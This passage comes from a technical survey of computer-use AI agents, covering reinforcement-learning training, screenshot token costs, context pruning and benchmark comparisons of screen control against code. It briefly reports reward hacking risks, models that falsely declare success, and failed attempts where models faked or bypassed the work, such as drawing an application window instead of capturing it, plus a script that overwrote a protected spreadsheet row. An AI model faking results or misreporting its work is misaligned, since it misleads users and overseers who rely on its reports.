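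*ComputerRL* (2025) combines mouse and keyboard actions with direct commands to applications. It ran thousands of environments in parallel and alternated reinforcement learning with periods of imitation to prevent entropy collapse, in which a model settles on a narrow set of actions and stops exploring. *Screenshots or Tools?* (Fan, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives its OSWorld score as 48.9%, but this doesn't measure screen control alone because the model can also use direct commands.

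In ByteDance's screen and game training, the model's choices often became more varied. They became less varied when the model could also use a terminal and other tools, so the loss of variety may depend on which actions a model has available.

### Why reinforcement learning is hard on a computer

Training in desktop environments is slow. UI-TARS-2 took about four seconds per round before ByteDance compressed it, so a 50-round attempt would last more than three minutes. Waiting for the slowest attempt in each batch would leave other machines idle, so ByteDance updates the model as soon as enough attempts have finished. *CUA-Lite* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) makes the environment itself lighter with copies of OSWorld's desktop that need no virtual machine, and offers more than 30,000 tasks with checkers.

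The reward also arrives late. If an agent fills in the expense form correctly but never presses Submit, a single failing score covers the whole attempt, including all the correct steps. ByteDance found that its value model's estimates often moved in the opposite direction to the rewards, so it trained the value model separately before starting PPO. It also adjusted λ, a setting between 0 and 1 that controls how far back the final reward reaches:

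λ = 1 − 1 ÷ (0.05 × length in tokens)

This gives 0.98 for an attempt of 1,000 tokens and 0.998 for one of 10,000, so the reward reaches further back in longer attempts.

Another remedy is to give feedback during the attempt. *ComputerSD* (2026) reports 47.9% on OSWorld-Verified for a small open model, EvoCUA-8B, trained this way. The score was 4.1 points lower when the model was rewarded only for the outcome, using GRPO, a common algorithm that compares several attempts at the same task. The improvement over the original model is less clear, because EvoCUA-8B already had a published score of 46.1%, possibly under different test conditions.

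Screenshots increase the compute needed to train on the attempts. Fan and colleagues report that their model uses roughly 2,000 tokens per screenshot, so 50 screenshots take up about 100,000 tokens. *SCALECUA* (2026) therefore splits image-heavy trajectories into segments for training.

The hardest problem may be the reward, because a model can learn to satisfy the checker without doing the task. A checker that looked only for a confirmation page would give the same reward whether the model claimed £18 or £81. ByteDance tested UI-TARS-2 as a judge on 300 attempts that people had labelled. It scored 83.8 on F1, a measure that penalises both missing successes and counting failures as successes, but it judged a relatively high share of failed attempts successful.

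ByteDance inspected the rewards by hand and found no substantial sign that the model was exploiting them. The company argues that a failed attempt usually contains many correct steps, so rewarding it by mistake does limited harm. This is plausible for attempts that almost succeed, but much less so if a model finds a repeatable way to get failed attempts rewarded.

Even an accurate reward can teach a model to use a tool more often without teaching it to use the tool well. When Fan and colleagues gave a model a bonus for using spreadsheet tools, its rate of use rose from 3% to 33%, but its accuracy on new tasks did not improve.

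### The strongest open systems of 2026

*SCALECUA* lists an OSWorld score of 56.5% for Mobile-Agent-v3.5, one of the highest published for a specialised open system. Such scores can fall sharply on other software. On *OpenComputer* (2026), a benchmark covering a broader range of desktop programs, GUI-OWL-1.5-8B completed 5.7% of tasks, compared with a reported 52.3% on OSWorld. EvoCUA-8B fell from 46.1% to 10.9%. Harder tasks could explain part of the drop, but the two models' ranking also reversed, which suggests their OSWorld skills transferred unevenly.

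Large, general open-weight models now look like stronger candidates. Kimi K3 performed about as well as Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol on most of Lu and colleagues' tasks. *OpenForgeRL* (2026) used an earlier version, Kimi-K2.5, to produce computer-use training data.

Model size still appears to affect performance. *OS-Omni* (Shen, Hsieh and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on 300 long tasks across desktops, phones and the web. The two small models, Qwen 3.8 27B and 9B, solved almost none. The best model, the proprietary Claude Opus 5.5, averaged 68.5%, compared with 77.3% for people.

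### What commercial developers disclose

OpenAI says that GPT-5.4 "includes new training for this kind of work" and that it explicitly trained the model to operate interfaces by writing and running code. The company says CUA combines GPT-4o's vision with reinforcement learning.

In *Developing a computer use model*, Anthropic reported that it trained Claude for its first computer-use release on a few simple programs, such as a calculator and a text editor, without internet access. It was surprised by how quickly the skill generalised. It also said that teaching the model to count pixels accurately was critical. Later Claude models may have been trained quite differently.

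The survey *Reinforcement Learning in GUI Agents* (2026) says that Anthropic used human feedback and constitutional AI, which trains a model against written principles. This description is second-hand and concerns safe behaviour more than learning to operate software.

Google named the base of its specialised model and, for Gemini 3.5 Flash, mentioned some training against prompt injection.

None of these accounts gives the amount of data, the reward rules or the gain from each stage. The three companies may use larger versions of the open methods, but they have not confirmed it.

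### How far general ability carries over

OpenAI credits GPT-5.4's computer use to better general visual perception, but the scores it reports suggest that other factors mattered too. From GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.4, the score on MMMU-Pro, a test of visual understanding and reasoning, rose from 79.5% to 81.2%, while the score on OSWorld-Verified, a test of computer use, rose from 47.3% to 75.0%.

MMMU-Pro may not measure the perception that screens require, such as locating small controls. Higher image resolution could also account for part of the gain, as it did for GPT-5.3-Codex. On WebArena-Verified, where GPT-5.4 could use the page's DOM as well as screenshots, it gained only 1.9 points over GPT-5.2. This pattern suggests that GPT-5.4 improved at working from screenshots, but either sharper images or the new training could have produced that improvement. OpenAI has not published a comparison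 that separates the two.

OpenCUA offers clearer evidence that task-specific training helps. Its starting model could already read images and follow instructions, but it completed very few tasks until the researchers trained it for computer use. Adding general text to the training data helped slightly.

Reasoning ability may help as well. Fan and colleagues tested two versions of the same 8-billion-parameter model using screen control alone. The reasoning version completed 30.5% of tasks and the other completed 25.4%, but the two also differed in other ways.

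General ability may matter more for how well the training transfers. In the *ComputerSD* experiments, outcome-only training improved small models on the kinds of task they were trained on but made them worse at most others. UI-TARS-2, a much larger model (230 billion parameters), was trained mainly in browsers but also improved on desktops and phones. The systems differ in too many ways to attribute the different results to size alone.

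Even the strongest models do better on some operating systems than on others. In Shen and colleagues' tests, GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon all beat people on Linux, but the best scores on macOS and iOS were 25.6 and 33.5 points below the human level. Developers may have trained their models more heavily on Linux because Linux virtual machines are easy to copy in large numbers, while the benchmark's macOS and iOS tasks require Apple hardware. The developers have not said that they did this.

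## Why screenshots fill the model's context

Screenshots take up a lot of space, which makes long attempts awkward to train on and causes the same problem for a finished agent. The model retains nothing between requests, so for each new action the harness must resend the instruction, the earlier actions and any earlier screenshots the model still needs. If it resends everything, screenshots soon make up most of the history.

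### How a picture becomes tokens

Vision models divide an image into small squares called patches and convert them into tokens. Under Anthropic's and OpenAI's current rules, the number of tokens depends on the image's dimensions, not its content, so a screenshot of a nearly blank expense form takes as many tokens as a screenshot of a crowded spreadsheet with the same dimensions.

Anthropic's *Vision*, a guide for developers, sets the patch at 28 by 28 pixels and counts one token per patch. Partly filled patches at the edges count in full, so both divisions round up:

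tokens = ⌈width ÷ 28⌉ × ⌈height ÷ 28⌉

A 1920 by 1080 screenshot is 69 patches wide and 39 high, which makes 2,691 tokens. Claude 4.7 and later models accept up to 4,784 tokens per image, and older models up to 1,568.

OpenAI divides an image into patches of 32 by 32 pixels and counts each patch as 1.2 tokens. A 1920 × 1080 screenshot needs 60 × 34 = 2,040 patches, or 2,448 tokens. At the "original" setting, GPT-6 Astra keeps almost any screenshot at full size and rejects images above 30,000 patches.

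Google lets developers choose a token budget for images. Google's *Media resolution* lists approximate budgets of 280, 560, 1,120 and 2,240 tokens per image for Gemini 3 and 4. The default is 1,120, and Google recommends the highest budget for computer use.

The table applies these rules, as they stood in October and November 2026, to four common screen sizes.

| Screenshot (pixels) | Claude 4.7 and later | GPT-6 Astra, "original" | Gemini 3 and 4, highest setting |
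|---|---|---|---|
| 1280 × 720 | 1,196 | 1,104 | about 2,240 |
| 1920 × 1080 | 2,691 | 2,448 | about 2,240 |
| 2560 × 1440 | 4,784 | 4,320 | about 2,240 |
| 3840 × 2160 | 4,784 (after shrinking) | 9,792 | about 2,240 |

Anthropic's page on computer use still estimates 1,000 to 1,800 tokens per screenshot. This estimate fits the 1280 by 720 size the page recommends for general desktop work, but it is too low for a 1920 by 1080 screenshot on a recent Claude model.

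### The same window as text

Longer text uses more tokens. If the expense system accepts typed commands, its reply to a new claim might be a single line of about ten tokens. Fan and colleagues cut every tool result to 1,500 characters in their experiments with agents that could use both screens and text tools. At the usual estimate of four characters per token, that is under 400 tokens, compared with about 2,000 for one of their screenshots. Without such a limit, a command that prints a long log can easily use more tokens than a screenshot.

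An accessibility tree, the structured list of a window's controls, also grows with the window's contents. Entries vary a great deal in length, but suppose each takes 20 tokens for the control's type, label and state. A form with a dozen controls would then take 240 tokens, less than a tenth of what a 1920 by 1080 screenshot takes on Claude. A window with about 135 controls would use as many tokens as the screenshot, and a spreadsheet that listed 2,000 cells would use 40,000. A harness can filter the tree, at the risk of removing a control the model needs.

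### The arithmetic of a long task

Suppose that each screenshot takes *s* tokens, each step adds *a* tokens of text, and the task lasts *n* steps. If the harness keeps everything, the history at the end holds about:

n(s + a) tokens

The model processes far more than this over the whole task, because the harness sends the first screenshot *n* times, the second *n* − 1 times, and so on. The request at step *k* contains *k* screenshots and the text from the *k* − 1 steps before it. Adding up all the requests gives:

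total = s × n(n + 1) ÷ 2 + a × n(n − 1) ÷ 2

If each of 100 steps adds a 1,500-token screenshot and 200 tokens of text, the history reaches about 170,000 tokens. Because the model processes the accumulated history at every step, it processes about 8.6 million tokens in total. A task twice as long would double the history but quadruple the total, to about 34 million.

If the harness keeps only the last three screenshots, the total for 100 steps falls to about 1.4 million tokens. More than two-thirds of that is text, so removing more screenshots would save relatively little.

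The next table replaces the round figure of 1,500 with the current values for recent Claude models, still assuming 200 tokens of text per step and 100 steps.

| Screenshot (pixels) | Tokens each | History at the end | Total processed, all screenshots kept | Total processed, last three kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1280 × 720 | 1,196 | 140,000 | 7.0 million | 1.3 million |
| 1920 × 1080 | 2,691 | 289,000 | 14.6 million | 1.8 million |
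| 2560 × 1440 | 4,784 | 498,000 | 25.1 million | 2.4 million |

These totals leave out Anthropic's tool definitions, which add 450,000 tokens over the task. Anthropic warned in May 2026 that well under 100 screenshots can fill a 200,000-token window. At 1920 by 1080, the window would now fill in fewer than 70 steps.

A harness can also waste tokens by accident. The harness in Google's sample code takes one screenshot after a group of actions but attaches it to the result of every action in the group, so a reply with three actions adds three copies of the same screenshot to the history.

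### Dropping old pictures without losing the cache

The simplest remedy is to replace old screenshots with a short placeholder such as "[Image omitted]". The model then loses anything that appeared only in those screenshots. If the agent read a reference number on the taxi receipt at step 5 and needs it at step 40, it must reopen the receipt unless it wrote the number down. Anthropic considers placeholders adequate for tasks of up to about 50 actions.

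Dropping pictures also interferes with prompt caching, in which a provider stores its processing of a request and reuses it when the next request begins with exactly the same content. Caching suits agents because each request normally repeats the previous one and adds a little at the end. Anthropic charges a tenth of the normal price for reused input, and OpenAI set the same ratio for GPT-5.4, at $0.25 per million reused tokens instead of $2.50. Caching makes the history cheaper to resend, but the tokens still take up space in the context window.

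The provider can reuse stored work from an earlier request only up to the first point where the new request differs. If the harness replaces an old screenshot with a placeholder, the provider has to process everything after it again. A harness that drops one screenshot at every step causes this reprocessing at every step.

Anthropic therefore advises dropping screenshots in batches. Its example lets up to 28 accumulate, then removes 25 at once. Between removals, the harness only adds to the history, so the cache keeps working.

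The table compares four methods for the task with 1,500-token screenshots. It assumes that reused tokens cost a tenth of the normal price, that storing them costs nothing extra, and that each removal makes the provider reprocess the whole request. The last column converts the total into the number of full-price tokens that would cost the same.

| Method | Largest request | Total processed | Equivalent at full price |
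|---|---|---|---|
| Keep every screenshot, no caching | 170,000 | 8.6 million | 8.6 million |
| Keep every screenshot, with caching | 170,000 | 8.6 million | 1.0 million |
| Keep the last three, dropping one per step | 24,000 | 1.4 million | 1.4 million |
| Drop 25 at a time, with caching | 57,000 | 3.3 million | 0.5 million |

On these assumptions, dropping a screenshot at every step costs more than keeping them all and relying on the cache. Dropping screenshots in batches costs about half as much as keeping them all, even though the model processes more than twice as many tokens as it would with only three screenshots.

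The batch method no longer suits Anthropic's newest models, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Opus 5.5. These models return records of their reasoning, which the harness sends back with later requests, and deleting a screenshot invalidates every reasoning record after it. Anthropic therefore advises developers not to delete screenshots from the history themselves. Developers can instead have Anthropic's service clear old tool results. If they delete screenshots anyway, a setting lets Claude continue without the affected reasoning.

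Providers also limit the number of images in a request. Anthropic accepts up to 600, or 100 for models with a 200,000-token window, and OpenAI accepts up to 1,500. For requests with more than 20 images, Anthropic limits each image to 3,000 pixels per side, although its computer-use page lists the limit as 2,000.

### What shorter histories do to accuracy

In *Screenshots or Tools?* (August 2026), Fan and colleagues measured how seeing fewer old screenshots affects an agent's performance. They tested Qwen3-VL-8B, a small open model, on 309 desktop tasks with a limit of 50 steps each. The model could use the screen or call text tools. Its history always included a one-line summary of every earlier action, and the researchers varied two things about the screenshots.

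The first test compared keeping the last four screenshots with keeping the last two. Another test omitted the next screenshot whenever a tool call succeeded, because the result was already available as text. The figures are averages over five runs of the reasoning version of the model.

| Screenshots kept | Tasks completed | Input tokens per task |
|---|---|---|
| Last four | 34.5% | 337,000 |
| Last four, none after a successful tool call | 32.3% | 342,000 |
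| Last two | 30.6% | 226,000 |
| Last two, none after a successful tool call | 30.6% | 220,000 |

Halving the number of screenshots cut the input by about a third but lowered the success rate by 3.9 percentage points. The second rule barely reduced the input, probably because only 2.8% of the model's steps were tool calls, so there were few screenshots to omit.

The rule is also flawed because the software counted a tool call as successful if it ran without an error. A find-and-replace command that matched nothing still returned a success message, and only the omitted screenshot would have shown that the document had not changed. This flaw would matter more for an agent that used tools often.

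Fan and colleagues suspected that the model did worse with two screenshots because it had not been trained with so few. They trained it further by reinforcement learning on 74 of the tasks, using two screenshots. It then completed 37.8% of all 309 tasks, compared with 33.0% for the original model with four screenshots, and used 53% as many input tokens as the original.

That comparison overstates the benefit of the shorter history, because most of the gain came from the 74 training tasks. On the other 235, the retrained model did about as well as the original model with four screenshots. The researchers also trained another copy the same way with the full four-screenshot history, and it reached 41.0% while using about 1.6 times as many tokens in total. The extra screenshots still seem to have helped, although an 8-billion-parameter model may depend on them more than a larger one would.

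### Summaries and written notes

A harness can have a model summarise the history, then continue from the summary and a few recent screenshots. Anthropic suggests telling the model to copy every user instruction word for word, because an agent that loses these instructions drifts away from the task. The summary also lists what the agent has finished, which approaches failed and what it should do next. For example, if the summary doesn't mention that Submit works only after the terms box is ticked, the agent may go back to clicking Submit without ticking the box.

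Anthropic's example triggers a summary at 150,000 tokens. Each summary also breaks the cache, so it should be a rare event.

The summarising model has to select what to keep before it is clear what later steps will require. It may leave out a receipt number that a later step needs, and such omissions are more likely on tasks as long as those in *OSWORLD 2.0*. The summary may also contain errors. If it wrongly records the claim as submitted, the harness has probably discarded the screenshot that would have shown otherwise.

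Checking the notes against the computer itself can catch such mistakes. *LongHorizon-Harness* (Ma, Huang and colleagues, 2026) divides the work among three roles, each played by a language model. A manager keeps a written record of the task and assigns one piece of work at a time. An executor carries out that piece with a fresh context. An auditor then inspects the files or the screen, without changing anything, and reports what the executor did. The manager marks an item complete only if the auditor's evidence supports it. After each round, the harness discards the executor's screenshots and reasoning.

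A design that combines a shorter context with auditing and replanning raised the share of *OSWORLD 2.0* tasks that Qwen 3.7-Plus completed from 2.8% to 8.3%. On a subset of 34 tasks, it raised Claude Opus 4.7's share from 20.0% to 34.3%. Because the design changes all of these together, the auditing and replanning may have contributed as much to the gains as the shorter context. Information can still be lost if neither the executor nor the auditor writes it down.

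### Keeping part of the picture

When a detail is hard to describe in words, such as which of several similar icons the agent selected, a harness can keep a small crop of the screen. On Claude, a 280 by 140 pixel crop uses 50 tokens, about a fiftieth as many as a 1920 by 1080 screenshot, but it doesn't show where the control was on the screen.

*MementoGUI* (Zeng, Hua and colleagues, May 2026) tested this approach. After each step, a second model rates how important the new screen is, describes it in a line of text and marks the relevant region. If the rating is high enough, the harness saves the text and a crop of the region. As entries accumulate, the second model merges the older ones into summaries and keeps a few of their crops. The agent receives this memory with the current screenshot and needs no further training. In a fuller version, the agent can also retrieve memories from earlier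 tasks.

The table shows how often each of two open models chose the same next action as a recorded demonstration on GUI-Odyssey, a set of phone tasks.

| History given to the agent | UI-Venus-1.5-8B | GUI-Owl-1.5-8B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 54.58 | 40.15 |
| Full history | 66.31 | 38.88 |
| Text summaries only | 62.18 | 45.45 |
| Notes and crops | 67.69 | 48.25 |
| Notes, crops and memories of earlier tasks | 68.32 | 49.45 |

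GUI-Owl did slightly worse with the full history than with no history. When the researchers removed the crops but kept the same system for writing notes, UI-Venus fell from 67.69 to 64.22 and GUI-Owl from 48.25 to 47.58.

However, on a set of web tasks, GUI-Owl-1.5-8B scored lower with the full memory system (16.42) than with no history (17.78). The test also differs from real use. It counts a valid alternative action as wrong, and even the best system matched the whole demonstration on only 3.57% of GUI-Odyssey tasks.

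This kind of memory also doesn't necessarily save tokens. Zeng and colleagues compared it with ordinary conversation history for two commercial models on two benchmarks, and token use rose in three of the four cases. On GUI-Odyssey, it rose by 68% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 26% for GPT-5.5. On the researchers' own benchmark, which has longer tasks, it fell by 17% for GPT-5.5. The memory may be worth having for accuracy alone, but a developer who wants to cut costs would have to measure its effect on token use.

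Zooming also adds tokens, because the model receives the close-up in addition to the full screenshot. The harness can offset this by making its ordinary screenshots smaller, since a 1280 by 720 screenshot uses less than half as many tokens as a 1920 by 1080 one.

### Taking fewer pictures

Batching actions also reduces the number of screenshots. In the earlier example, taking 50 screenshots instead of 100, with the same amount of text overall, would cut the total from 8.6 million tokens to about 2.4 million.

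A missed click can spoil the rest of a batch of actions, so Anthropic recommends batching when the actions do not depend on each other's visible results, such as filling in several boxes in a form. It advises against batching when the agent is exploring or recovering from an error.

### Why a million-token window does not settle the matter

On a recent Claude model, a million-token window holds about 340 steps with 1920 by 1080 screenshots, enough for many tasks with nothing deleted. But the harness would still have to resend the history at every step, so the model would process about 168 million tokens over those 340 steps. Caching would make this cheaper. Long requests can also count extra towards usage limits. When OpenAI released GPT-5.4, its coding product Codex counted requests above 272,000 tokens at twice the normal rate.

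Models can also get worse at using information when the input is very long, which Ma and colleagues call context rot. OpenAI tested GPT-5.4 on Graphwalks, which gives a model a long list of links in a network to trace. In the breadth-first search (BFS) version, the model has to work out which points can be reached from a given starting point. GPT-5.4 scored 93.0% on this version with inputs of up to 128,000 tokens, and 21.4% with inputs between 256,000 and a million tokens.

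The decline was more gradual on MRCR, in which the model must retrieve the right one of eight very similar items from a long conversation. GPT-5.4 scored 86.0% on conversations of 64,000 to 128,000 tokens, 57.5% on those of 256,000 to 512,000, and 36.6% on longer ones. An agent that kept every 1920 by 1080 screenshot would pass 256,000 tokens at about step 89.

These results date from March 2026, and newer models may well do better. Both tests use text, and they depend more on the history than a typical click does, since the latest screenshot often shows everything the model needs. The tests are more relevant when the agent has to find one detail among dozens of similar screens, such as the amount on the third of forty receipts.

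## How screen control differs from coding and tool calls

If those forty receipts were text files, an agent could find the amount on the third one with a single command and no screenshots. Many other computer tasks have a similar shortcut. Models that operate screens can usually also write code, so for each task the developer or the model has to choose between clicking, writing a script and calling a purpose-built tool.

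### One spreadsheet, three routes

Suppose an accountant keeps her department's purchase orders in an Excel workbook. She has locked row 2, a baseline entry that nobody should change. She asks an agent to add two approved purchases, a camera and a keyboard, below the existing entries.

An agent that works through the screen opens the workbook in a spreadsheet program, scrolls to the first empty row, clicks a cell, types the item and presses Tab. It sees the page as the accountant does, including coloured headings and pop-up warnings. If it tries to type in row 2, the program blocks the edit and displays a message. The agent can also put the camera's price in the wrong column, and it can't see rows that have scrolled out of view.

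To add values to a spreadsheet, a coding agent writes a few lines of Python that open the file, find the last filled row, write the new values beneath it and save. It refers to cells by exact addresses, such as D14, so it can't select the wrong cell by clicking a few pixels off, as an agent controlling the screen might. It can also work on a copy, compare the copy with the original, and discard it if anything other than the intended cells has changed.

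However, the script may bypass the lock. An Excel workbook is a compressed folder of XML text files, and the lock is a setting in one of them. The spreadsheet program enforces it when someone types in a cell, but code that edits the file directly can ignore it. A saved total could also leave out the camera until someone opens the workbook. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) point out in *WeaveBench*, a benchmark that mixes screen and command-line work, that a spreadsheet recalculates when someone enters a value in the program but not when code writes to the file.

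The third route is a dedicated tool, perhaps called "add purchase", that takes an item, a supplier and an amount. Its developer can make it always append a row and never touch row 2, which makes it the safest of the three for this job. But with it the agent can do only what the developer anticipated. If the accountant also wants a comment beside the camera explaining an exception, and the tool has no field for comments, the agent needs another route.

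| | Screen | Script | Dedicated tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the agent receives | A picture of the visible cells | Any part of the file, as text | The tool's reply |
| Precision | Depends on hitting the right cell | Exact cell addresses | Exact values in fixed fields |
| Feedback | The next screenshot, with any warnings | Printed output and error messages | A success or error message |
| Testing and undoing | The program's undo command and a visual check | A trial on a copy, then a comparison of the files | Whatever the author provided |
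| What it tends to miss | Rows out of view | Locks, recalculation and layout | Anything the author left out |

Task 035 in *OSWORLD 2.0* is a harder version of this job. An accountant wants the month's approved purchases added to an order form, while her manager keeps changing the rules in a chat channel. GPT-5.5 edited the workbook's XML directly and overwrote the protected row instead of appending the purchases. Each row in the XML has a number, and code that writes to a number already in use replaces that row's contents. No spreadsheet program is involved, so no warning appears.

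Claude Opus 4.7 relied more on the visible interface for the same task and kept the workbook's structure intact, but it missed the approval of one employee's Salesforce request. Both models failed, but only GPT-5.5's mistake came from the method it used.

### The same tasks by screen and by command

Comparisons between screen agents and command-line agents are often hard to interpret because the two attempt different tasks. *GUI vs. CLI* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gave both the same 440 desktop tasks in 18 applications, with identical starting files and checkers. Most tasks came from *OpenComputer*, whose instructions described menus and clicks. The researchers rewrote those instructions to state only the desired result.

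Screen agents could use only the mouse and keyboard. The command-line agents had to use CLI-Anything, a collection of ready-made commands for each application. They could read files to check their work, but their instructions prohibited editing files directly or writing programs to get around the commands. The study therefore compares screen control with dedicated tools, and provides little evidence about agents that can write any code.

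The best screen agent, GPT-5.4, completed 59.1% of the tasks in full. The best command-line agent, GPT-5.5 running in OpenAI's Codex, completed 48.2%. The gap was much wider when the same model used both methods. GPT-5.4 completed 59.1% by screen and 24.3% by command, and Claude Opus 4.7 completed 55.9% and 24.3%. Commands were faster, though. GPT-5.5 averaged 188 seconds per task with them, while GPT-5.4 averaged 456 seconds by screen.

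Zhou and colleagues then examined 80 failed attempts from the best agent on each side. They traced 93.8% of the command-line agent's failures to commands that were missing or did not work as documented. One task asked for four chapter labels in Audacity, an audio editor. Every screen agent added them through the program's menus, but every command-line agent failed because the commands could not reliably save labels to the project.

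Among the screen agent's failures, 61.3% came from carrying out a procedure wrongly, such as skipping a confirmation or stopping too soon, and 38.7% came from not finding the right control. On a task that involved drawing a four-page diagram, for example, screen agents ran out of steps with only part of it drawn, while the command-line agents created the pages, shapes and connectors directly. The saved file is essentially a list of labelled objects, even though drawing a diagram looks like a visual task.

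To find out how much the missing commands mattered, Zhou and colleagues had GPT-5.5 compare the commands with the checkers. The original commands could satisfy only 37.6% of the conditions the checkers tested. GPT-5.5 then repaired the commands until they could satisfy every condition, and its success rate rose from 48.2% to 69.3%, about ten points above the best screen agent's.

The 69.3% figure is an upper bound, because someone repairing commands for real work has no answer key showing what the next task will need. It is still strong evidence that poor commands held the command-line agents back more than poor models did.

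The repairs did not improve results on spreadsheet tasks, even though these seem well suited to commands. GPT-5.5 completed 17 of the 36 tasks with the original commands and 15 with the repaired ones, while GPT-5.4 completed 22 using the screen. The two-task drop could easily be chance. On web tasks, GPT-5.5 scored 35.3% with both sets of commands, while GPT-5.4 scored 88.2% using the screen.

The researchers also told the screen agent which menus and buttons to use. On 176 tasks, this cut GPT-5.4's average time from 397 to 315 seconds but raised its success rate only from 59.7% to 60.2%. Evidently the model had been losing time looking for the right procedure, but knowing the procedure rarely turned a failure into a success.

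### When the agent can write any code

Two other experiments let the text-based agent write its own code, which is closer to how coding agents normally work. In *OpenComputer*, Claude Sonnet 4.6 attempted 343 tasks either by screen or with a mix of CLI-Anything, shell commands and Python. Li and colleagues ran GPT-5.5 on OSWorld both ways, and their coding agent never saw the screen. The table shows the percentage of tasks each model completed by each route.

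| Experiment | Model | What the text-based agent could use | By screen | By text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhou and colleagues | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Ready-made commands | 49.1 | 25.2 |
| *OpenComputer* | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Ready-made commands, shell and Python | 73.0 | 67.2 |
| Li and colleagues | GPT-5.5 | Shell and code | 77.3 | 79.1 |

The screen's large advantage shrinks once the agent can write its own code, and it disappears in the last row. Sonnet 4.6 appears in the first two rows, so a difference between models cannot explain that part of the change. The choice of tasks might explain some of it, because *OpenComputer* ran this comparison only on tasks that suited a command line.

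Writing code was also much faster than using the screen. In *OpenComputer*, Sonnet 4.6 took 141 seconds per task with code and 622 by screen. In Li and colleagues' experiment, GPT-5.5 needed an average of 14.3 exchanges per task with code and 29.0 by screen. The difference was larger for spreadsheets, where it needed 9.8 exchanges with code and 30.3 by screen, although the success rates were almost identical (91.5% with code and 89.4% by screen).

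The agent that could not see the screen did better even at image editing, completing 57.7% of tasks in GIMP, compared with 42.3% for screen control. It did worse in the word processor, completing 78.3% of tasks compared with 87.0%.

These scores are not comparable with ordinary OSWorld results because Li and colleagues replaced the benchmark's own checkers with a GPT-5.5 judge. The judge inspected the machine to determine whether the agent had done what the user wanted, by any method. This is fairer to an agent that edits files, since some of the original checkers look for a particular state in the interface. It also means that one model both did the work and judged it, although the researchers reviewed the judge's decisions by hand.

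### Tools that models leave unused

Most commercial agents can both control the screen and call tools. OSWorld-MCP, a benchmark by Jia and colleagues, adds text tools to OSWorld's desktop tasks and lets the model choose between clicking and calling a tool at each step. MCP, the Model Context Protocol, is a common standard for connecting models to tools. Adding tools helped only a little, raising the success rate from 40.1% with the screen alone to 43.3% with both, according to figures from Li and colleagues.

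One reason is that the models seldom used the tools. Fan and colleagues report that even strong models called one on only 36.3% of OSWorld-MCP's tasks. To find out why, they gave the reasoning and non-reasoning versions of Qwen3-VL-8B a set of 120 tools, which could help with 230 of their 309 test tasks.

The tools raised the reasoning version's success rate by 4.0 percentage points but lowered the weaker version's by 5.9. The weaker version sometimes invented tool names, and it wrongly declared success on 33.0% of tasks, compared with 21.7% for the reasoning version.

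Even the reasoning version called a tool on only 55 tasks. The tools covered 16 of the 17 tasks in VLC, a media player, but neither version used them there. In the word processor, the reasoning version used tools on about half the tasks, but its success rate dropped from 51.3% to 45.2%. Some of its calls had the wrong settings, and it may have used tools more often on hard tasks.

Other systems have had more success combining code with screen actions. In CoAct-1 (2025), several agents share a task and some of their actions are code. Lu and colleagues cite it as evidence that code can replace long sequences of clicks and help agents finish more tasks.

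### Tasks that need both

On most benchmarks, a model can complete the tasks using only the screen or only text-based tools, so its ability to combine them goes untested. Li and colleagues designed WeaveBench's 114 tasks to require both. In one example, the agent sees a burst of errors on a monitoring dashboard, edits the web server's configuration file, and returns to the dashboard to check that the errors have stopped. In the best attempt at each task, agents switched between the screen and text-based tools a median of 16 times.

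The best pass rate at release was 41.2%, from Claude Opus 4.7 running in Anthropic's coding harness, Claude Code. The same model scored 13.2% in OpenAI's harness, Codex. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 35.1% in Codex and 14.9% in Claude Code, so each model did far better in its own company's harness.

Li and colleagues also removed one route at a time, using a third harness called OpenClaw. Claude Opus 4.7 passed 35.1% of the tasks with both routes, 3.5% with text alone and 1.8% with the screen alone. This confirms that the tasks need both routes, as intended, but not how common such tasks are in ordinary work. Part of the need comes from the required output, because every task asks for screenshots as well as structured files. In 11 of the 114 tasks, that output is the only reason the agent needs both routes. The screen-only score was also low because screenshots filled the models' context windows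 before the tasks were finished.

Combining screen control with command-line work creates a kind of mistake that neither produces alone. In one attempt, GPT-5.4 edited a Word document's XML from the command line, then opened the document in a word processor to check it. The word processor displayed an old copy from its memory. GPT-5.4 treated this as a failed edit, repeated the work, and overwrote the correct file with an out-of-date version.

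Misreading the screen caused under 4% of 1,735 failed attempts by Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4. Faking or bypassing the work caused 35.2%, for example when a model drew a picture of an application window instead of capturing the real one. Stopping too early or losing track of the task's state caused another 30.4%.

### Which route models and products choose

When models can choose how to do a task, they differ in how much they use the screen. In *OSWORLD 2.0*, 78% of GPT-5.5's effort went to code, files and APIs (interfaces through which programs send each other requests). For Claude Opus 4.7, about 37% went to these methods and about 37% to using the screen.

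These shares come from one run per model, and the models had different controls. Claude used Anthropic's computer tool, while GPT-5.5 issued even its mouse actions as Python code, which may have encouraged it to write more code. The benchmark's researchers use the shares to describe what the models did and draw no conclusion about which method works better.

Any such share also depends on what counts as using the screen. Li and colleagues analysed GPT-5.5's work on WeaveBench and found that it took screenshots with a shell command 2.2 times as often as with the screenshot tool they had given it. It also used scripts to move the mouse and press keys. Screen operations made up 33.9% of its actions when the researchers counted by tool, and 62.9% when they counted by what each command did.

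GPT-5.5's preference for code led it to fail in OSWORLD 2.0 when the user needed something that would still work inside the application. One task required an animated slide in WPS, an office suite. GPT-5.5 watched the tutorial and identified the right effects, but then produced a series of rendered images that the user couldn't edit as slide objects. Opus 4.7 worked through the program's own controls but couldn't use them well enough to complete the task, and produced only approximate pictures.

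Switching between methods without settling on one may work worse than sticking with either one. MiniMax M3, which switched most often, scored zero on 45% of tasks, compared with 19% for GPT-5.5 and 31% for Opus 4.7. But MiniMax M3 was also a weaker model in general, so it may have switched because it was struggling.

Some products set in advance which method the model tries first. The Decoder's *Anthropic lets Claude take control of your desktop* describes a research preview from 2026, limited to Macs at the time. Claude first tries the services that the user has connected, such as Slack or a calendar, and takes control of the desktop only when it has no other means of access. In the purchase order example, it would use a connection to the accounting system if there was one and otherwise click through the spreadsheet.

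OpenAI lets developers choose whether to use its screen tool, have the model write scripts, or have the model call their existing automation tools.

### Does progress in coding carry over?

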